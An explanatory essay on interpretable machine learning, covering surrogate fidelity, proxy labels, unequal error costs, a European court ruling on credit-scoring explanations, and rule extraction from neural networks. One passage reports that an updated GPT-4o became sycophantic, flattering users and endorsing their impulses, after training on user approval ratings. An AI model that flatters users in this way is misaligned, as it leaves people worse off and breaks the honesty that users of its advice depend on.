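# Informativeness in Interpretable Machine Learning: What a Model Can Tell Its User, and Why Its Objective Is Not the User's

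## What does it mean for a model to inform its user?

Informativeness is one of the goals of interpretable machine learning, the field that studies how people can understand models learned from data. A model, or an explanation of it, is informative when it gives people information beyond the prediction that they can use for their own purposes. Often this is information about how the model works. The goal exists because developers train a model to do well on a numerical score, while its users have other aims, such as choosing a treatment or contesting a refusal. Many researchers pursue informativeness through rule extraction, building if-then rules or a decision tree that describes what a trained model does.

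A bank might build a lending model from records of past loans. Each record lists facts about the borrower, such as income and late payments, along with a label, which is whether the borrower repaid. In supervised learning, an algorithm uses many such records to produce a model that predicts the label for a new applicant. The algorithm adjusts the model to minimize some quantity, called the objective, such as the average prediction error on past loans. If the model is a large neural network, a loan officer could look at every number inside it and still not know why an application failed, so researchers call it a black box.

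An explanation is anything the bank shows a person about the model or its prediction besides the prediction itself. One kind is a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate the complex one. Here the surrogate could be a single if-then rule that predicts default if the applicant has missed more than two payments and owes more than half a year's income, and predicts repayment otherwise.

Suppose the bank tries the network and the rule on 100 old loans. The network's output matches the label on 85 of them, so its accuracy is 85%. The rule's output matches the network's on 90, so its fidelity is 90%. On the ten loans where they disagree, the network is right seven times and the rule three times, so the rule's accuracy is 85 − 7 + 3, or 81%. Both are wrong on twelve loans, which count toward the rule's fidelity because it copies the network's mistakes. The bank wants the rule to copy those mistakes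 if its question is about the network, but not if its question is about borrowers.

Comprehensibility, how easily a person can follow a set of rules, is harder to measure. Researchers mostly use size instead. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual measures, such as the number of splits in a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), and shows that trees of the same size can differ in how easy they are to follow. It compares two trees that tell apart two species of iris. Each has three splits and misclassifies two flowers, but the first question in one tree already sorts the flowers well, while the first question in the other sorts them badly and makes sense only once the tree is complete.

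### Two accounts of the goal

Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the metrics researchers commonly use to score models need only predictions and labels. People also ask for explanations, which Lipton takes as evidence that they want something these metrics don't measure, possibly trust, fairness or informativeness, among other things.

The argument about informativeness depends on whether software or a person acts on the model's output. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a spam filter that automatically discards any message scoring above a threshold. In other settings, the model helps a person decide. Its training objective may still be to reduce error, but, in Lipton's words, "the real-world purpose is to provide useful information".

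An answer can be accurate without being informative. Lipton gives the analogy of a PhD student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, it may well be the best choice, but the answer is not much use because the student cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. If the adviser adds that the reviewers there care mostly about theory, a student with doubts about her main theorem can take that into account.

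In Lipton's other example, a diagnosis model might support its output by pointing to similar past cases. One way to find them is to compare the internal numbers that a neural network computes for each patient. Software looks up the earlier patients whose numbers are closest to the current patient's and shows them to the doctor. The doctor learns nothing about the calculation, but she can look at the earlier tumours and judge whether the resemblance matters.

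Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, identify the same goal in a survey of roughly 400 publications. They observe that the problem a model solves is not the problem its user faces, and conclude that the user needs a great deal of information to relate the two. The lending model predicts default, but the loan officer has to decide whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A default may cost the bank far more than a lost customer, and the default label may be only a proxy for what the bank cares about.

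In their table of goals, informativeness has by far the most references, with more than a hundred. Transferability, roughly the hope of reusing a model or its lessons elsewhere, has about fifty, and trustworthiness has nine. Informativeness is also the only goal whose intended audience is listed as "All". The reference counts show researchers' stated reasons for building explanations, but they aren't evidence that anyone learned from them.

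Barredo Arrieta and colleagues first write that explainable models should give information about the problem the model tackles. But they then report that the goal in most of the papers is information about the model's inner relations, and that the stated reason for almost all rule extraction methods is to find a simpler understanding of what the model does internally. A good set of extracted rules directly describes the model's inner relations, but it gives information about the problem only if the model is right.

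Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability as the details and reasons that make a model's functioning clear to a given audience. They include explanation by example among their techniques, but value it as a way to understand the model better. Lipton, by contrast, values the similar cases because they help the doctor, and holds that an explanation can inform "even without shedding light on a model's inner workings".

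Lipton's notion seems closer to what users want, but it is much harder to check. Anyone with access to the model can compute fidelity as a percentage, while measuring usefulness requires a person with a task and some way to value the help they got. Usefulness also leaves more room for plausible but false explanations, a danger Lipton raises. Lipton describes a system that pairs a game-playing program with a second model that puts its strategy into words. Its developers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given earlier, so its sentences may be plausible without describing why the program moved as it did.

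### The model, the case and the world

People want different kinds of information from a model. A compliance officer at the bank wants to know how the model works across all applications. A refused applicant wants to know why it gave this output for her. An economist may instead want to know what the loan records show about why people default. An explanation that serves one of these people can be useless or misleading to another.

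Questions like the economist's are the oldest in this literature. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, distinguished two goals of data analysis, prediction and information about how nature connects inputs to outcomes. Statisticians at the time tended to get this information from simple models with readable coefficients. Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from such a model describe the model's mechanism and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it poorly.

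Breiman's main example is a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables each. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a readable method that doctors knew well, had an error rate of 17.4%, and its coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 were the important ones. A logistic regression using only those two variables had an error rate of 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives.

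Breiman then ran a random forest, a black box in which many decision trees vote, and got 12.3% error. To find out which variables the forest depended on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among held-out patients and recorded how much the error rose. Shuffling variable 12 or 17 raised it most. The two are closely correlated, and a forest using either one alone had 14.3% error. Logistic regression on variable 12 alone had 15.7% error, less than logistic regression on all nineteen variables.

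The opaque model therefore gave more reliable information, and it even led to a better simple model. Breiman concluded that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information". With 155 patients, the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight people, so this one dataset cannot establish a general rule. But it does show that a model may be readable by anyone and still give its users wrong information about the world.

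*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) uses Portuguese school records to show the problem of learning about the world from a model that nobody can read. A researcher wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their mathematics skills. A linear model predicts the mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, as 10.46 plus 0.77 for every point by which the pupil's Portuguese grade exceeds the average. The coefficient 0.77 is an answer to her question. A neural network that uses all the recorded attributes cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to anything about pupils.

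The way round this is to treat the network as a whole. Write Y for the mathematics grade, X for all of a pupil's attributes and P for the Portuguese grade. A perfect model m under squared error would output m(X) = E[Y | X], the average mathematics grade among pupils with those attributes. Averaging its outputs over pupils who share a Portuguese grade gives

E[Y | P] = E[ m(X) | P ],

which is what the researcher asked for. A real network only approximates m, so the answer carries an error that she has to estimate. In this example the estimate is dependable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and poor outside that range, where there are few pupils. The answer is also about association. It would not tell her whether teaching more Portuguese raises mathematics grades.

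Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish this from auditing a model. An auditor is suspicious of the model and checks it against a standard, while a scientist wants to learn from the model and so has to trust it. The scientist needs the audit first, but the two can want opposite things from the same tool. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a model's output among its input features. Of the two common ways to compute them, the "interventional" version breaks the statistical ties between features, so a feature the model never uses gets no credit. The "observational" version keeps those ties, so an unused feature can get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses.

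In one test, a model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index zero credit, while the observational version gave it a noticeable share. A user who read the observational result as a description of the model would be wrong.

The better version depends on the question. For refused loan applicants, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by their credit and reset them one by one to the average. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the observational one. For cancer research, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of those 40 genes. Both tests are somewhat artificial, because the loan test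 measured changes in the model's prediction rather than in anyone's ability to repay, and the drug response was synthetic. But the reversal is what one would expect if explaining the bank's model and explaining a disease are different tasks.

### Different users, different information

People who use a single system also need different things from it. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical decision tool. The physician has to reconcile its output with her clinical expectations and justify a recommendation. The patient needs some confidence in that recommendation and may have to explain it to family. Other staff need to know enough to give the treatment properly, and the developers want to see where the tool fails. Much of the literature would group the physician, the patient and the other staff together as "end users".

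Suresh and colleagues propose describing what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal, practical or personal, and it can concern machine learning, the subject matter or the wider social setting. A patient with no training in statistics may notice an error that no developer would. Needs include debugging a model, acting on its output, learning about a field and contesting a decision, and a person's job title does not determine which they have. In an interview study they cite, one person had a model that predicted surgeons' future performance but wanted only to learn what makes a surgeon good.

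That qualifies the "All" in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' table. Everyone may want information, but not the same information. Practitioners seem to find this difficult. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Twenty said they had wanted to understand patterns in data, and eighteen to debug a model (respondents could choose several goals). Fifteen reported trouble explaining the results to end users. The sample is small and may lean towards people who like these methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues also point out that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model and still too coarse to give anyone insight.

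### When disclosure fails to inform

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what separates information from mere disclosure. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in that position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and CK asked for it.

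She received a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later referred the case, that score showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her not creditworthy. She had been told something about a calculation, but nothing she could use to contest the refusal.

At the other extreme, the Vienna court's expert set a minimum list that included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data earn the same value. The minimum also included scores from the surrounding twelve months so that CK could check the answer.

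On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, if CK would have passed with a different address, telling her so would take one sentence, and she could contest it.

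The Court's reasoning comes close to Lipton's idea of informativeness. The Court found that the Dutch and Portuguese versions of the regulation use words for "useful" where the English has "meaningful", and it treated the meanings as complementary. It then tied the content of the explanation to the person's need to express a view on the decision and to challenge it. An explanation that met this test would cover how the procedure works and why it produced this result, but it need not show whether such scores predict unpaid phone bills.

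Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases, but it did not order companies to publish their methods. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much of it the person may see.

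## Why is the problem a model solves not the problem its user faces?

A loan officer uses a prediction in order to act, but training takes no account of what she will do with it. Write X for the recorded facts about a case, Y for its label and m(X) for the model's output. Training searches for the model m with the smallest expected loss,

E[ L(m(X), Y) ],

where the loss L is a penalty for outputs that differ from the label.

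The officer has to choose among actions, such as lending or refusing. The payoff u of each action depends on the true state of the world, S, which she cannot see. She knows X and often something more, Z, that nobody recorded. Her problem is to find the action a with the largest expected payoff,

E[ u(a, S) | X, Z ].

If her choice affects the outcome, S depends on a as well.

The two problems have the same solution only under special conditions. The label has to record the true state, and the training objective has to give each mistake the same weight the officer would. Her action must not change the outcome, new cases have to resemble the training cases, and she must have no useful information that is missing from the model's inputs.

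Real tasks seldom meet all of these conditions, and that is not always bad. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) use similar notation in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* to study when a person and a model together can do better than either alone. One possible reason is that the person and the model have different inputs. A doctor can see how ill a patient looks, and a judge learns about a defendant by talking to him, but developers would struggle to put either kind of information into a dataset.

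### Errors with unequal costs

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Missing an illness counts as 10 units of harm, and testing a healthy patient counts as 1. Model A flags 40 patients, all of them ill. Model B flags 90 of the ill patients and 100 healthy ones. The clinic could also do without a model and test nobody or everybody.

| Policy | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Accuracy | Cost |
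|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 0 | 94% | 600 |
| Model B | 90 | 100 | 89% | 200 |
| Test nobody | 0 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Test everybody | 100 | 900 | 10% | 900 |

Model B is less accurate than a policy of testing nobody, even though that policy is the most expensive of the four options. B makes 110 errors to A's 60, but 100 of B's errors are needless tests, which cost less than missed illnesses. B is a better choice than A whenever a missed illness costs more than twice as much as a needless test.

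This difference between the two problems is probably the easiest to repair. Suppose a model outputs a calibrated probability of illness, p, so that about 20% of patients who score 20% are ill. The expected loss is then 10p for skipping the test and 1 − p for ordering it. The test is worthwhile when p is above 1/11, or about 9%, whereas a yes-or-no model tuned for accuracy would flag a patient only above 50%. With the probability, but not with a yes-or-no output, the doctor can apply the lower threshold without retraining the model, and a colleague who weighs the two errors differently can choose another.

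### Labels that stand in for something else

Calibrated probabilities are much less useful when they are for the wrong outcome. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) calls a predictive algorithm valid when it predicts what people think it predicts. One of its examples is software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers often train it on re-arrests, since the police record arrests but cannot record every crime. Arrest rates differ by race even for some crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates, so a model may predict re-arrest accurately but reoffending quite inaccurately.

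Many US health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, studied one widely used product and, unusually, could see its inputs, outputs and objective. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The health system used this prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for extra help and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th.

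The algorithm predicted costs well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more active chronic conditions, systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher, and more severe diabetes and anaemia. Their costs were similar because Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care and less trust between patients and doctors.

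They then simulated a selection without this bias. In the algorithm's ranking, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To isolate the effect of the label, they trained three new models in the same way on the same records, changing only what each predicted. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients whom each model ranked highest.

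| Label used in training | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although any of the three labels might seem a reasonable choice by the usual measures of performance. Even the last label is a proxy, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed.

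The doctors could have corrected the algorithm, since they saw information from each patient's records when the system prompted them, but they corrected it only a little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with one that combined health and cost, without changing the rest of the system. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include an improved version in a later release.

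In a more recent case, involving a language model, the proxy was users' approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

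Ratings help show whether an answer was useful, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Someone who asks whether to quit a job for a doubtful business plan may give encouragement a thumbs-up even though it leaves them worse off. OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the model.

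### Outcomes that depend on past decisions

Even a good label may be missing for many of the relevant people. A bank, for example, finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, put such problems into a single framework that maps the causal links between recorded facts, past decisions, labels and the outcomes people care about. They identify five sources of target variable bias, their term for systematic differences between those outcomes and the labels.

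Outcome measurement error affects re-arrests and medical costs, and it can occur in any task. The other four arise only when decisions influence the outcome or whether anyone observes it. With selective labels, some people have no recorded outcome, like the applicants the bank refused. Selection bias occurs when past decisions depended on people's characteristics. If loan officers refused most applicants from one district, the bank has few records from that district, and its model will probably be less accurate for new applicants from there.

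Confounding is harder to detect. Suppose the officers also held interviews, kept no notes, and lent to people on low incomes only if the interview went well. The low-income borrowers in the bank's records would then be unusually reliable. A model trained on those records would underestimate the risk of lending to other people on low incomes, and more records of the same kind would not correct the error.

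The remaining source, intervention effects, matters when a decision is meant to change the outcome. If a school tutors struggling pupils, its records will show many of them passing. A model trained on those records may rate similar pupils as low-risk, but the school wants to know who would fail without a tutor. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this error leads models to underestimate risk for high-risk people who would benefit most from help. A well-known pneumonia model made a similar mistake when it predicted a low risk of death for asthma patients because doctors had treated such patients aggressively.

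Testing on held-out cases doesn't reveal these errors, because the held-out labels have the same faults. Guerdan and colleagues recommend, as one alternative, training a model on one proxy and testing how well it predicts others. Coston and colleagues describe such a check on a child welfare tool, which estimated the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home. Its scores also identified children at higher risk of emergency visits or hospital stays for injury. The researchers who ran the check took this as evidence that removal was a reasonable proxy for harm. This is useful evidence, though two proxies can agree because they share a bias.

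### Aims missing from the objective

In bail decisions, the data lack some outcomes, and a model's objective can omit some of the judge's aims. Judges in the United States decide whether to jail or release defendants before trial, which depends on predicting what each defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges with an algorithm trained to make this prediction. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, so the comparison could not simply check both sets of decisions against the records.

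They got around this partly by relying on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. A researcher can take the defendants whom lenient judges released, whose later conduct is on record, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matches a stricter judge's. If a smaller share of the remaining defendants commit crimes than of those the stricter judge released, the algorithm has chosen better.

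In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

A judge may have aims other than preventing the outcome the algorithm predicts. If she cares most about violent crime or racial inequity, a decision that looks like a poor prediction may serve her purpose well. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore examined these aims separately. In their simulation, all categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the same gains were possible while racial disparities shrank. These results address the concern well for the aims they could measure, but less well for considerations such as a defendant's culpability or the value of his freedom. The simulation also assumed that nobody could overrule the algorithm.

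In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. If these judges had useful private information about risk, it should have made them more accurate. Some may have had other aims, and a measure of accuracy could count decisions that served those aims as mistakes. Even so, the result makes it hard to assume that a person in charge will make up for what the model lacks.

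Developers leave some aims out of a model's objective because they can't express them as numbers. In Lipton's example of hiring, an employer wants productive staff but also has to act ethically and legally, and developers can't directly optimize a model for ethics or legality. Rastogi and colleagues mention bankers who weigh an applicant's risk but also want to maintain their relationships with clients.

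Guerdan and colleagues recommend looking for such omissions with a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which the developer imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns remain. A bank that could perfectly predict defaults would still have to decide how much a long relationship with a client is worth. Better data or a larger model would not settle that question.

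### When the cases change

In the clinic example, model B had the lower cost for a group in which one patient in ten was ill. Suppose the clinic starts screening the general public, where only 20 people in 1,000 are ill, and each model still catches the same share of ill people and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones. Model A now misses 12 people, for a cost of 120. Model B misses 2 and flags about 109 healthy people, for a cost of about 129. Model A now has the lower cost, though the models and the costs of errors are the same as before.

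Some distribution shifts have causes unrelated to the model, as when a shop adds new products and its customers' tastes change. Others happen because people respond to the model. Lipton points out that a borrower can improve her debt ratio, an input to US credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. Her score goes up, but she is no better able to repay. If enough people do this, the score predicts repayment less well, and a test on old records will not show the decline. Coston and colleagues therefore want developers to ask before deployment how the setting might change and whether the model would remain reliable.

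### Can a proxy serve the user better?

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that training a model on exactly what its user wants to know can lead to worse decisions.

Their main example is advertising. An advertiser wants to find the people whom an ad will cause to buy, and many of the likeliest buyers would buy anyway. Write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the ad and Y(0) for the outcome without it. For people with features x, the average effect of the ad is

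τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ],

and the ad is worth showing when τ(x) is large enough to cover its cost. A person whose chance of buying rises from 80% to 81% would come near the top of a list of likely buyers. One whose chance rises from 10% to 20% is a much better target.

The advertiser could estimate τ(x) directly, but only needs to know whether the effect is above or below a threshold. Suppose an ad pays for itself if it raises the chance of buying by at least 1 percentage point, and its true effect on some group is 3 points. An estimate of 9 points is off by 6 but leads to the right decision, while an estimate of 0.5 is off by only 2.5 and leads to the wrong one. A method that minimizes the average error in the estimates may therefore lead the advertiser to choose the wrong people.

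Effects are also hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the ad. Fernández-Loría and Provost show how much this can matter using data on 13,979,592 users from the advertising platform Criteo, which had shown an ad to a random 85% of them. They trained two decision trees on four-fifths of the data. One estimated the ad's effect using all the users in that training data. The other predicted whether people would buy without the ad, using only the users who had not seen it, less than a sixth as many.

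They then used each tree to choose whom to target among the remaining users. However many people they targeted, the tree that ignored the ad's effect produced at least as many purchases as the other tree. Features that predicted buying also predicted responsiveness to the ad, and buying was much easier to predict.

Fernández-Loría and Provost expect predicted outcomes to be a reasonable substitute for estimates of an intervention's effects when the outcomes are correlated with the effects and easier to estimate, and when the user only needs to rank people. They note that this approach has failed in some customer retention campaigns, where it is important to identify people the intervention has a negative effect on.

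The health programme came close to meeting these conditions. Costs and needs were highly correlated across all patients, costs were easy to measure, and the health system only needed a ranking. The programme still passed over many sick Black patients, because the relation between cost and need differed by race. The advertiser was better placed than the health system to notice a failure, since Criteo's randomized data recorded purchases with and without the ad. Fernández-Loría and Provost themselves urge firms to test such policies with randomized experiments.

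Their argument is about making good decisions, and a proxy can support good decisions while misleading the people who study it. The successful tree outputs the chance that a person will buy without seeing the ad. This makes no difference if software places the ads, but a marketing manager who studied the tree to find out why the ad works would learn only who tends to buy without seeing it.

### Experiments that assume the gap away

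Most experiments on how people use predictions have left out these problems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments, most published between 2018 and 2022, in which people made decisions with the help of a model. In 66 of them, the design assumed that the label was the true target, that people had no information the model lacked, and that decisions had no effect on outcomes.

The other six experiments each relaxed one assumption. For example, two on house prices gave people facts the model did not have, and two on court decisions considered aims besides the predicted risk. None of the 72 experiments varied the effect of decisions on outcomes or combined several sources of bias.

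One of the 66 asked people to estimate the number of jellybeans in a picture and tested whether delaying the model's recommendation helped. The number of jellybeans doesn't depend on anyone's decision, and there is little doubt about the right answer. Guerdan and colleagues think results like these are most likely to carry over to similar tasks, such as judging forest cover from satellite images, but lending and child welfare are very different.

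The assumptions also affect how researchers interpret disagreement with a model. If they define the label as the truth, they conclude that a participant who rejects a prediction matching it has trusted the model too little. But a social worker who rejects the same kind of prediction may have noticed that the model is predicting the wrong thing. Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment that could distinguish these two situations.

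## How are rules read from a network's weights?

A social worker who suspects that a model predicts the wrong thing could make her case better if she knew how it makes its predictions. Rule extraction is one way to find out. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for turning what a trained model has learned into symbolic statements.

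*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the usual classification of rule-extraction methods. Decompositional methods derive rules from the network's internal units and weights. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. An example is TREPAN, the algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995). Eclectic methods combine the decompositional and pedagogical approaches.

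### A unit as a rule

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by weights w₁, …, wₙ and compares the sum with a threshold θ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ.

In older networks, the unit's output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sum grows. It is close to 1 when the sum is well above the threshold and close to 0 when the sum is well below it. If every input is also close to 0 or 1, a person can treat the inputs as true or false statements and the unit as a logical rule about them.

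In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik describe a unit Z with seven inputs, A to G. The weights on A, C and F are near 6.1, the other four are near 1.1, and the threshold is 10.9. If A and C are on, the sum is at least 12.2, so one rule is "if A and C, then Z".

This reading fails if inputs can be partly on. With A at 1 and both C and F at 0.5, the sum is again 12.2, so Z is on although only one of its strong inputs is fully on. Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found that the units did stay close to 0 or 1. They also found that training had not much changed what each unit stood for, which is necessary for naming A and Z in the finished rule.

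The most direct way to find all of a unit's rules is an exhaustive search that Towell and Shavlik call SUBSET. It checks every subset of the unit's incoming links and keeps those whose weights are enough to exceed the threshold whatever the other inputs are. Z's seven incoming links have 2⁷, or 128, subsets. Removing the redundant ones leaves three rules: Z is on if A and C are on, if A and F are on, or if C and F are on. Chaining the rules for every unit reproduces the whole network, as long as each unit is always either on or off.

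Each extra input doubles the number of subsets to search, so a unit with 50 inputs has more than a quadrillion. Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* describes a partial remedy of trying the largest weights first, then pairs of large weights, and stopping at some maximum number of conditions. Shortcuts like this make the rules less accurate. The output can also be very repetitive. If a unit comes on when any five of ten equally weighted inputs are on, SUBSET needs 252 separate rules.

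### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists often amounted to a simple count. Their algorithm, NofM, therefore looks for M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N listed conditions are true. Its six steps work as follows for unit Z.

1. Group links with similar weights. A, C and F form one group, and B, D, E and G form another.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight, here 6.1 or 1.1.
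3. Remove any group that cannot affect whether the unit is on. One strong input plus all four weak ones gives 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is below the threshold of 10.9. Two strong inputs give 12.2 without any help. The weak group never matters, so it goes.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, so that the simplified units still behave as on-off switches.
5. Write each unit as a rule. Z is on if 6.1 times the number of true statements among A, C and F is more than 10.9.
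6. Remove the arithmetic where possible, which leaves "if 2 of {A, C, F}, then Z".

Few real units are this simple. Step 3 usually relies on a heuristic that drops any group that is not needed to classify any training example correctly, though a dropped group may be needed for other inputs. If several groups remain at step 6 and different combinations of them can reach the threshold, the algorithm leaves the rule as a weighted sum.

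Towell and Shavlik tested NofM on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognize promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. The other was to find splice junctions, the borders between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The networks' initial weights came from biologists' existing rules, which Towell and Shavlik's earlier algorithm, KBANN, converted into a network. KBANN gave each condition in a rule a heavily weighted link and added lightly weighted links elsewhere so that training could revise the rules. Before training, the rules classified only 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly.

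On held-out examples, the extracted rules were at least as accurate as the trained networks and clearly more accurate than SUBSET's rules. In earlier tests, the extracted rules had beaten the networks on both problems. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the networks had overfitted, meaning that they had learned accidental patterns in the training examples, and that averaging and deleting weights removed some of this overfitting. As evidence, they report that the rules' accuracy fell less between training and test examples than the networks' did. Also, when they changed the training method to reduce overfitting, the networks improved while the rules stayed about the same, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

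*NeuroRule* (2026) reports a similar effect with a very different method, which evolves rule sets to imitate a network. Concise rule sets sometimes outperformed the network, especially on cases unlike the training data. Such rules are more useful for replacing the network than for auditing it, because they leave out some of its mistakes.

The promoter rules replaced a network of about 3,000 links, though Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are "somewhat murky". Several are still weighted sums of partial matches to a DNA sequence. But the researchers did learn something about biology from them. Training had made a large part of the original rules irrelevant, and a program that revised the rules directly, without a network, dropped the same ones, so it is more likely that those rules were wrong about DNA than that NofM had lost them. The new rules also allowed imperfect matches where the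 old ones had required every base to fit, and showed where a change of base mattered most.

NofM works only on networks that start from such domain rules, because in a network with random starting weights the links do not fall into clear groups and the units have no names. Ciatto and colleagues call a representation local if each number in it stands for an identifiable concept, and distributed if a number means almost nothing without its neighbours. KBANN starts a network with a mostly local representation, but ordinary training tends to produce a distributed one.

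### Proving a rule with intervals

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun uses validity interval analysis to extract rules without interpreting single units. The method takes a proposed rule about the whole network, such as "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the class is C", and tries to prove it by contradiction.

The algorithm assumes that the inputs lie in the stated ranges but that the network's output falls on the wrong side of the threshold. It then gives every unit an interval that must contain its activation, starting with 0 to 1 if nothing narrower is known. It works forward through the network to calculate the lowest and highest values each unit could take given the intervals in the layer before. It also works backward to rule out values that are incompatible with the intervals in the layer after. Each calculation is a linear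 program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The intervals can only shrink, and if they become inconsistent, no input fits the assumption, so the rule holds for every input in the ranges.

Unit Z is a small example, now with inputs anywhere between 0 and 1. One candidate rule is that Z's sum exceeds its threshold of 10.9 if A and C are both at least 0.9. If the rule were false, the sum could be 10.9 or less with A and C in that range. But A and C alone contribute at least 0.9 × 12.2 = 10.98, so the rule is true. With a limit of 0.8, they contribute at least 9.76, so there is no contradiction, and the rule is in fact false. In a network with several layers, however, the algorithm may fail to prove a true rule, because it analyses each layer separately and can overestimate what the layers do together.

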